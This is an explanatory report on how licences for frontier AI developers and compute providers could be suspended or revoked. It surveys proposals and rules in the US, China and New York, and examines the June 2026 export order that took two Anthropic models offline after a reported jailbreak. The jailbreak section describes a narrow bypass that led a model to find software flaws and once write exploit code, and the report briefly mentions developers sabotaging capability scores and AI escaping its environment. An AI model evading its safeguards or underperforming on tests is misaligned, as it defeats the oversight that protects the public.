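# Licence suspension and revocation procedures for frontier AI developers and compute providers

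## What an AI licence is and how it can be lost

A licence is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Banks, airlines and drug makers work under licences, and the authority that grants a licence can usually suspend it for a time or revoke it, in which case the holder must apply for a new one. Some lawmakers and researchers want to license frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and compute providers, which sell or rent the chips and data-centre capacity that training needs. A licensing scheme needs rules for suspending and revoking licences as well as for granting them. These rules must settle how much evidence is needed, whether a model goes offline before or after the company can respond, and how long a suspension can last. These questions are harder when the evidence comes from outsiders such as an auditor, a rival company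 or a foreign regulator, because the authority must then decide how far to rely on work it did not do.

Registration differs from licensing in that the authority does not judge whether a company is fit to operate. The company reports who it is and what it does, and the authority adds it to a list if the form is complete. The law does not always keep the two apart. The U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" to include registrations, along with permits, certificates, charters and any "other form of permission". It is therefore more useful to look past the name and check whether an official can refuse the company or later remove it from the list, and whether carrying on after that breaks the law.

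A voluntary commitment fails this test because the company that made it can drop it. A fine penalises a company for something it did but lets it keep operating, so the American statute lists fines separately from the suspension or revocation of a licence.

### What a licence could cover

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the making of a frontier model into hardware, training and deployment, and notes that a government could require a separate licence for each stage or a single licence covering all three. In his example of separate licences, drawn from the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. A government could also license the company as a whole, as it does with a bank, or license independent verification organisations, which are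 outside auditors that assess how developers manage risk.

The choice matters for suspension because an authority can halt only what the licence permits. Suspending a data centre's licence stops every customer who trains there, including those nobody has complained about. Suspending a release licence takes the model away from the public but leaves it on the developer's servers, where staff can still use it and thieves can still reach it. Smith similarly points out that a rule covering only deployment would not prevent another country from stealing a model from a badly secured cluster during training. Suspending an auditor's licence does not stop any model, but it casts doubt on every assessment the auditor has signed.

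### The stages of a case

Suppose an auditor reports that a licensed model will guide an untrained user through making a nerve agent, and that the developer's filters do not catch it. This report is the trigger, but an accident, a whistleblower's letter or a foreign regulator's decision could equally have been one. The authority must first decide whether the report warrants opening a case.

The authority next tells the developer in writing what it has heard and what it may do about it. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure Act* requires this for licences generally. Before an agency can lawfully open proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance". *Opportunity for compliance*, a regulation for explosives dealers from ATF (the federal bureau for alcohol, tobacco,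 firearms and explosives), gives the dealer 15 days from receipt of the notice to respond.

Fifteen days is a long time to leave a model online if it can teach people to make nerve agents, and both rules allow exceptions. The statute requires no warning where the holder acted wilfully, or where "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The explosives rule has a similar exception, but the official has to allege it in the notice, so the dealer knows which exception to contest. Such exceptions allow an interim suspension, which takes effect before a full hearing.

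At the hearing, which may be oral or entirely in writing, the developer responds to the case against it. It might argue that the auditor tested an old version, that the instructions do not work, or that a new filter has fixed the problem. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The model goes back online if the authority had to show that it is dangerous, but stays offline if the developer had to show that it is safe.

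The authority can then drop the case, attach conditions, continue the suspension or revoke the licence. The developer may appeal to a court or tribunal and ask for a stay, an order that the decision has no effect during the appeal. A suspension can end in reinstatement, because the developer has fixed the fault or won its appeal, or in revocation. It can also lapse, which means its time runs out and the model returns without any decision.

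### Why the ground matters

Authorities take licences away for different reasons, and the reason determines what a holder can usefully say in reply.

A licence holder loses eligibility when it stops meeting a condition of the licence, for example because its insurance has run out or a new owner does not qualify. This need not involve wrongdoing, and the facts are usually easy to check. A developer breaches a duty if, for example, it skips a required test or lies about the result. Disputes over a breach are about what the company did, and often about how deliberate it was.

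The difficult case for AI licensing is a model that is dangerous even though its developer has done nothing wrong. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager argue in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of a 2023 white paper, that a model can cause harm even if neither its developer nor its user intends any, because developers cannot yet reliably control what models do. They add that researchers keep finding new capabilities in models after release. A developer could therefore pass every test the law requires and still have a dangerous model.

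A procedure built around breach works badly when a company has obeyed every rule and a danger emerges anyway. It offers the company a chance to "achieve compliance", but there is no broken rule for the company to start obeying. A legislature can fix this by making continued safety a condition of the licence, so that danger itself counts as a failure to comply, though the developer then bears the risk of discoveries that no one could have made earlier. Either way, the law should probably keep the finding of danger separate from any finding of blame, because a company that expects a suspension to imply wrongdoing has a reason to fight a halt it might otherwise accept.

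### Two kinds of error

The authority in the nerve-agent case could stop a safe model or leave a dangerous one running, and no procedure removes both risks while the facts are uncertain. Anderljung and colleagues describe the same tension in AI regulation generally, between stifling innovation and moving too slowly to keep up with the technology.

A little arithmetic shows what the trade-off depends on. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the model is dangerous. Let *c* be the daily cost of keeping a safe model offline and *h* the daily harm from a dangerous one that stays up. If a suspension prevents all of the harm, suspending during the case is the cheaper mistake to risk when

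*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

If the harm is twenty times the cost (an invented figure), the threshold is 1/21, a little under 5%. An authority that believed these numbers would suspend even when the evidence was very probably wrong. That sounds outrageous as grounds for ending a company's licence, but much less so for pausing a model for a week.

The effects of delay also favour suspension. Harm from a dangerous model adds up for as long as the model runs, and may grow each day as more people find the dangerous capability. Some of it can't be undone. Far more people can misuse a frontier model than can train one, as Anderljung and colleagues note, so a single theft or leak can put the capability permanently out of the authority's reach. Smith thinks speed may be the most important attribute of an AI regulator. A wrongful suspension also does more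 harm the longer it lasts, as customers move to a rival or a hospital goes without software it relied on, but the authority can at least switch the model back on.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the 5% threshold. First, suspension may not prevent much harm. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, copies will keep running whatever the authority orders. If a halt prevents only a tenth of the harm and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises from under 5% to one in three. Second, *p* has to be estimated from evidence, and if an authority is known to act on thin evidence, rival firms have an incentive to supply it.

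This suggests a low standard of proof for a short interim halt and a much higher one for revocation. It also suggests holding the hearing soon after the halt, which limits the harm from a wrongful suspension while keeping the model offline until the case is heard.

### Who needs official permission today

No US federal statute requires developers to hold a general licence to train or release a frontier model. The government requires export authorisation for many shipments of advanced chips, and it can act against a model without a general licensing scheme, as it did in June 2026 with an order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and manage the models' risks, but they do not need the Commission's approval before release. Britain does not license frontier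 models either; its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers.

China comes closest. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the mainland public. A provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover any popular chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they regulate the release of a model but not its training.

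On paper, the filing looks like registration. The procedure comes from China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, which Toner, Creemers and Webster translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). A provider files within 10 working days after launching its service. If the papers are complete, the regulator has 30 working days to grant the filing and publish a number. The 2023 measures deal with "administrative permits" in a separate article, which suggests that the drafters did not think of a filing as a permit.

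In practice, a filing seems to work much like a licence for a company that wants Chinese consumers, because the regulator treats operating without one as a reason for removal. Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that, in July 2026, the regulator announced that a campaign against AI misuse had taken down more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents. Failure to register a model was one of the targets, but the total also includes other violations, such as poor content filtering and missing labels, and there is no breakdown. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, found that local penalties that year also centred on content safety and filing.

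The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator's periodic notice of filings, reports 1,245 filed generative services as of 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications, which use a model that someone else has already filed, had completed a lighter registration with local offices. Neither figure is a count of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

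The 2023 measures provide for suspension in a single article. Where other laws set no penalty, the authorities warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or if "the circumstances are serious", they order it to suspend the service, so a serious case can lead to suspension without a chance to correct the fault. The article sets no maximum length for the suspension and no test for lifting it, and it does not mention a hearing, so a provider would have to look for those protections in China's general administrative law. A separate article covers services from abroad. If one does not comply, the regulator has other state bodies apply "technical measures" against it.

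An earlier draft also included fines and the termination of services. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), a commentary on the final text, notes that the government deleted both, leaving suspension as the harshest step. Rules that took effect in July 2026 brought both back for AI companions and other human-like services. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), authorities can first halt new sign-ups or suspend the service while the provider corrects a fault, and in serious cases can order it to stop offering the service. The fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for a large technology company, so the order to stop is the real sanction. The rules also require a provider that discovers a major safety risk to restrict or suspend its own service, even if no one is at fault.

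Companies sometimes withdraw services before a regulator orders them to. Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) reported that on 15 July, the day the companion rules came into force, two of China's big chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, shut down the features that let users build their own agents. Doubao attributed this to a product adjustment, though the date makes it hard to believe that was the only reason. When a company withdraws a feature without being ordered to, there is no official decision that anyone can appeal.

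A provider can also lose the filing itself. Under the algorithm rules that Toner and colleagues translated, the regulator cancels a filing obtained with false materials. It must also cancel the filing when another authority has closed the provider's website or revoked its business licence for grave violations, and the article does not require the regulator to re-examine the facts.

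## Licensing schemes proposed for frontier AI

Outside China, most proposals for licensing frontier AI focus on who should need a licence and what they should have to show to get one, with much less detail on how a company would lose it. None of the schemes below is in force, and licensing has lost support in the United States. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are their own plans for managing risk. A company that only has to publish a plan has no permission for an authority to suspend, though some bills before Congress, such as the *FRONTIER Act* in the House of Representatives, would put the development and deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight.

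### Licences without a procedure for losing them

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as one possible way to enforce safety standards, and left open whether it was warranted yet. If someone discovers a significant new capability after release, they recommended repeating the risk assessment and updating the model's safeguards. They also described an option between unrestricted release and no release, in which the model stays available but with limits on how it responds to risky instructions. An authority could use this approach for suspensions; in the nerve-agent case, it might order the developer to block questions about chemistry instead of taking the whole model offline. In the summary of their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues did not specify who would order such a step or how quickly.

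Smith suggests that a company might have to keep meeting requirements throughout training and deployment to "maintain" its licence. He also describes a scheme that would require a licence only for release, but with conditions on how the company trained the model. Under this scheme, if evidence of lax security during training came out a year after release, the developer would have failed a licence condition that it could no longer meet. Smith does not discuss suspension, revocation, hearings or appeals.

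ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI, makes a firmer proposal for three licences in its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual sums a chip performs) to train. A cloud company or data centre would need a compute licence if it operates above 10^17 FLOP per second. The third licence would cover applications that developers build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if the application adds no significant capability. A data centre at the compute threshold would take about three years at full capacity to perform 10^25 operations, so the compute licence would cover many sites too small to train a licensed model in a reasonable time.

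The regulator could take away a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and prosecute it for breaking any of four prohibitions. Three concern AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that can escape its designated environment and AI that improves other AI. The fourth bans AI without a "safety case", a robust argument that it will not use its dangerous capabilities. This ban would make the regulator's job much easier because, in practice, it would put the burden of proof on the developer. An auditor reporting on the nerve-agent model would have to prove only that the developer's safety case fails, not that the model is dangerous.

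Under the brief, compute providers must also track hardware and check who their customers are, but it does not specify what happens to a provider that fails to do so. It lets an AI Safety Board order the shutdown of models or applications without stating the grounds for such an order. It does not cover notice, hearings, deadlines or appeals, and it does not distinguish temporary suspension from permanent revocation.

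ControlAI's American version of the brief keeps the licences and the Board's shutdown power but omits the sentence about taking licences away. The *Administrative Procedure Act* would fill part of the gap, since it normally requires notice and a chance to comply before a federal agency opens proceedings against a licence. It might not help every developer, because the prohibitions also apply to models below the thresholds. Developers of those models need no training licence, so an order to shut one down would not suspend a licence.

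### A model bill with an emergency power

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research organisation, proposed a new federal agency for frontier AI in a full draft statute, announced in *Release* (2024). *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a section-by-section commentary on the draft, describes four separate permits for "high-concern" systems, covering hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment.

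An authority could make it unlawful merely to possess the model by suspending the permit for the weights, which it could not do by suspending a release licence. The developer would then presumably have to delete the model or hand it over.

The draft is generous to companies applying for a permit. Three randomly selected judges have 60 days to evaluate the application, with help from private technical experts. A company that is refused a permit can go to an appeal board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. The commentary calls this structurally backwards because it gives the company several attempts at approval, when the worst error is to approve a dangerous model.

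Under the bill, the President can declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security and then suspend permits, seize weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. The emergency can last up to a year, and only Congress can extend it. Ignoring an emergency order is a felony, and according to the commentary, felonies under the bill carry prison terms of 10 to 25 years. A company that thinks an order is unlawful therefore has little choice but to obey it before challenging it in court. The commentary's account of the emergency section includes no notice, hearing or appeal. The commentary treats some of the bill's other enforcement rules as standard and does not describe them, and these may include an ordinary power to revoke permits.

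The commentary accepts that a government that gains special powers in an emergency has a reason to declare one. It replies that someone must be able to stop a dangerous AI project immediately, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. That is a good argument for letting the President act first, but not for letting the halt last up to a year before anyone else has to agree. A power that expired after 30 days unless a court or Congress renewed it would meet the same need.

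The bill also requires some developers to stop training without waiting for an official decision. A developer training a "medium-concern" system, initially one that uses at least 10^24 FLOP, must test it every month. If the system scores 80% on any one of the specified benchmarks, the developer must report this and stop training, because the system now counts as high-concern and needs permits. This rule takes effect quickly and leaves little to dispute except the score. However, the developer runs the tests and has a reason to keep the score down. The bill makes deliberately sabotaging a score only a misdemeanour, which the commentary considers too lenient.

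The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes a revised bill in which permits would depend on independent private audits. If an auditor later changed its mind, the permit would lose part of its basis, so the law would need a rule for whether the permit ends immediately or the agency first examines the auditor's reasons.

### New York's hearing rules

The most detailed procedure is in a New York State bill, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*. It would require a licence to operate many kinds of "high-risk" AI, including systems that recommend medical treatment or score people for credit, and a supplemental licence for each further system a company develops. The bill is not specifically about frontier models.

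Under the New York bill, the secretary of state could suspend or revoke a licence if the company broke the law, failed to report or disobeyed a demand, or if any fact emerged that would clearly have justified refusing the licence. The secretary could try to use this last ground against a developer that has done nothing wrong but whose model turns out to be dangerous. However, the bill's test for refusing an application is about the applicant's "ethics, experience, character and general fitness", and the developer could argue that a newly discovered capability has no bearing on any of those.

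Ordinarily, the company gets at least 15 days' notice of a hearing, where it can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine opposing witnesses. The decision must rest on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the case against the company is more likely right than wrong. The company then has 30 days to appeal in writing to the same department that made the decision. To have an independent judge review the decision, the company would have to rely on New York's general law on challenging state agencies.

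Under the bill, the department can suspend a licence before a hearing in two ways. It can suspend a licence for up to 30 days pending an investigation, for "good cause" or where there is a substantial risk of public harm or of the system's code spreading beyond control. It can also suspend a licence if its order includes a finding that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires" emergency action. The second suspension lasts while the department pursues revocation, which it must do promptly, though the bill sets no deadline in days. Neither clause stops the department from using the second power when the first suspension runs out, so the 30-day limit may protect a company less than it seems to. The bill also allows immediate revocation where necessary to protect the public, although it is hard to think of a case where a suspension would not protect the public just as well.

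For open models, whose code anyone can download, the bill treats the hosting platform as the operator. A suspension would therefore apply to a company that may not have built the model and may know little about the alleged fault.

The bill also sensibly requires the department to send any final finding of a violation to other state agencies that have licensed the same business. Each agency then reviews the finding and decides for itself whether the company has also violated the licence that agency issued, whereas China's regulator must cancel an algorithm filing once another authority has closed the provider's website.

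### Capture, delay and small companies

Critics of licensing worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A captured regulator might be slow to suspend a favoured company or quick to suspend its rival. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill lets officials consider an applicant's reputation, and *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* warns that such discretion could favour insiders. The bill guards against capture by having judges chosen at random and banning senior officials who own AI shares or have worked at a frontier lab in the past three years.

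ControlAI's American brief suggests that fees from regulated companies could fund the agency. Because there are few frontier developers, each might supply a large part of the budget, and an agency that lost a developer's fee by suspending its licence would have a reason to avoid suspensions. Requiring developers to keep paying during a suspension would remove that reason, but the agency would still lose the fee if it revoked the licence.

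Slow approvals can prolong a suspension as well as delay a licence. Suppose New York suspends a model for 30 days and the developer writes a better filter within a week. If the filter counts as a "modification" because it changes how the system makes decisions, the developer needs written consent before using it in a public version. The secretary has 30 business days to reply and can extend this by another 30, about twelve weeks in all, so approval could take longer than the suspension. The bill reduces this risk by treating a change as approved if the secretary misses the deadline, and by exempting minor corrections and security improvements from consent. The secretary should have only a few days to review a fix for the fault that caused the suspension.

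Suspensions also hurt small companies more, since a company with one product may not survive a month without revenue. Smith warns that excessive regulation could entrench a few powerful companies. Anderljung and colleagues expect frontier rules to affect only a handful of well-resourced developers, because training such models is likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Their argument is reasonable for a scheme with a high compute threshold, but not for New York's bill, which would cover a start-up selling diagnostic software.

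### Certifying whole countries

National licensing does little about a developer in a country with weak rules. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (countries or other places with their own laws) instead of companies. They model it partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* gives two examples of how a jurisdiction could fail, by having rules that are too lax or by not enforcing them.

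Under their own laws, participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, because every country is normally tempted to keep trading with an offender and leave enforcement to the others. A state that kept trading would then risk losing its own certificate.

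The certifying organisation would have to compare very different legal systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the jurisdictions address the same four functions but differ in nearly everything else. Only the European Union and Korea use a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself to decide which models to cover. A quarter of the legal instruments apply to a single sector, such as finance. The organisation would have to judge whether a patchwork of sector rules is as good as a general AI law, and reasonable people could disagree.

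### A developer in country A and a compute provider in country B

Suppose the organisation finds that country A has stopped enforcing its testing rules. One developer there has kept testing anyway and has broken no rule. It trains its models in country B, which is certified, on machines rented from a licensed compute provider.

The finding is about A's government, so the government answers it. Test results showing that the developer's model is safe would be irrelevant. When A loses its certificate, the developer's licence in A remains valid because A's law has not changed, and the developer can keep selling its model there.

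However, it can no longer sell to customers in B, because B bans imports that contain AI from uncertified countries. The ban also affects companies that have built the model into their own products. For example, B could stop admitting cars that contain the model, even from a carmaker in a certified third country.

What the provider may do depends on how B has written its export rules. If the provider ships chips to A, it has to stop. Renting out machines over the internet doesn't involve shipping chips, though, and Trager and colleagues describe export controls on inputs "such as specialized hardware", which may or may not include remote access. B also has to define where an AI model comes from. If a company based in A trains a model in B, under B's supervision, the model could plausibly count as B's.

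If the rules do cover remote access, the provider must cut the developer off, perhaps halfway through a training run. The provider keeps its licence if it obeys, but B's regulator can suspend it for an ordinary breach if it keeps serving the developer. The hearing would probably be about whether the provider served a customer from A, and the provider might have no chance to argue that A should have kept its certificate. Banks can face the same difficulty after a foreign finding. B's officials would be reluctant to make an exception, because B could lose its own certificate for being lenient.

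The developer has lost its foreign customers, and perhaps its computing power, although no authority has brought a case against it. It cannot get them back by complying because it already complies. This outcome has some justification, because a clean record in A means little once A stops enforcing its rules. A company with a lot to lose may also press its government to resume enforcement.

Both arguments allow for checking the developer individually. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could monitor companies directly for states that want this, so it might already have staff who could inspect the developer. B could let companies from A apply for an inspection and keep trading if they pass. Too many exemptions would reduce the pressure on A, so each exemption should probably be short and limited to particular models. A notice period before the trade restrictions begin would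 also let the provider finish or safely stop its customer's training run.

### An agreement that approves each training run

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. ControlAI's training licence begins at ten times that size, so every run that needs the licence would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities, and smaller runs would need neither. People could still use existing AI.

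The agreement would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. The coalition's inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to these facilities, so compute providers would be overseen by them as well as by any national regulator.

This would change the outcome for the developer from A, because the coalition approves each run itself and does not depend on A's regulator to vouch for the company. If A's government broke the agreement, the coalition could let the developer finish an approved run in B while its inspectors watched. It could also halt a dangerous run directly, without waiting for trade restrictions to work. A developer with its machines in A would be worse off, since Scher and colleagues propose chip export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and would have the coalition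 disrupt work towards superintelligence if needed.

Choosing who decides disputes would be difficult. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement so that it can respond quickly. Most of the leading developers are also based in those two countries. A company from elsewhere that lost its approval would be challenging a body led by its main competitors' home governments, so it would have good reason to want an independent party to hear its case.

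## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The first US order to limit the release of a frontier model was issued under export law rather than a licensing scheme. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. It held no hearing and set no end date, and it lifted the order after 18 days.

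### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its later account of the dispute. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies use the model to find and fix software flaws.

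The US government knew about Fable before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes weeks of pre-launch testing with American and British officials. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an unnamed source close to the company who says that officials received several notices of the release and did not object. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), cites an unnamed person close to the company who said the government had approved the release.

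On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. Two people familiar with Amazon, cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), said that Jassy had raised it on a White House call about something else and that officials there sent him to Bessent. Axios's sources describe a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called officials to share its report and at least five other companies also called.

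The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and both models were offline by about 10 pm. Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

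### What the jailbreak showed

Amazon would not discuss what it told officials, so the fullest account of its findings comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play them down. On the night of the order, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company had seen a demonstration in which this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

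The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about harder targets, because a request that gets past Fable's filters reaches a model far better at hacking than Haiku. Anthropic responds that the bypass was narrow and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

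The administration took a much more serious view. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still counsels the administration, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked Fable the sort of question that software defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

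An independent test could have resolved much of this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, is part of Lutnick's department. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is fair, CAISI's judgement would have been most useful on 12 June.

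Amazon's motives do not look suspicious. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and it promptly told the company about the jailbreak. Jassy also reportedly told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. The other five companies' motives are harder to judge because Axios did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any competes with Anthropic.

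### The government's case for acting

The government's best argument comes from Anthropic's own warnings. The company had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public. Fable was a Mythos-class model behind filters, so if the filters failed, the public would get what Anthropic had chosen to withhold. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who remarked that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

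Officials also say they tried persuasion first. According to Sacks, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after chief executive Dario Amodei refused. Fortune (2026) reports that senior officials told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of requests. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access.

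These are reasonable grounds for a short halt, since attackers could have used a jailbreak as serious as the one Sacks described while officials and engineers argued. But they don't justify an order with no end date, because engineers from Anthropic and the government could examine the evidence together within days.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan summarise a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos and later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

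Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, though Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order. If officials' real concern was whom Anthropic trusted with Mythos, a hearing about Amazon's jailbreak would not have addressed it.

### An order made by letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the department's export bureau confidentially tell a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

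Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on something that had needed no permission, and Anthropic had no licence. This had the effect of an interim suspension, but the government could argue that the *Administrative Procedure Act*'s rule on notice and a chance to comply does not apply when there was no licence to suspend.

Export law also explains the order's unusual scope. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order applied to foreign users everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not forbid Americans from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access. The government had reportedly asked for a shutdown that afternoon, though the order did not formally require one.

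Lawyers disagree about whether export law covers remote use of a model. A Fable user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never receives the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three published opinions in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

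One possible reply is that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to vast numbers of questions. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers, such as instructions useful for cyberattacks, might themselves count as controlled technology. He called the legal framework plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Another mismatch is that the regulation behind the order concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied his licence requirement to the whole world.

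The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, which would mean Anthropic had an opportunity to comply and turned it down. A source at the company said it received a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that the caller did not explain. A written notice, even a one-page email, would have prevented this dispute.

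Lutnick gave legal grounds but few facts. He cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence services could obtain the models, but Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern. The company learned about the jailbreak through conversations, and said on the night of the order that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It had read a report that it inferred was the basis for the decision.

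The restriction applied "until further notice", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience and explained how to apply for a licence. Reports of the letter do not mention a hearing or any way to appeal the requirement itself. Anthropic's meetings with officials served some of the purpose of a hearing, since its engineers could dispute the evidence. But the company was negotiating with the department that had issued the order, and no neutral person had to decide who was right.

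The order does not seem to have had much scrutiny inside government either. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, went to court before Anthropic did. It sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. A suspension of less than three weeks can easily end before a court decides whether it was lawful, even if it has already done most of its damage.

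### What it took to lift the order

The government never published the conditions Anthropic had to meet, and officials suggested different ones. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass.

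Anthropic could meet the first condition by writing a better filter. It had little control over the second, and many security experts think no developer can currently meet the third. On 18 June, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to Lutnick. According to Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked him to explain, among other things, the criteria for restoring access.

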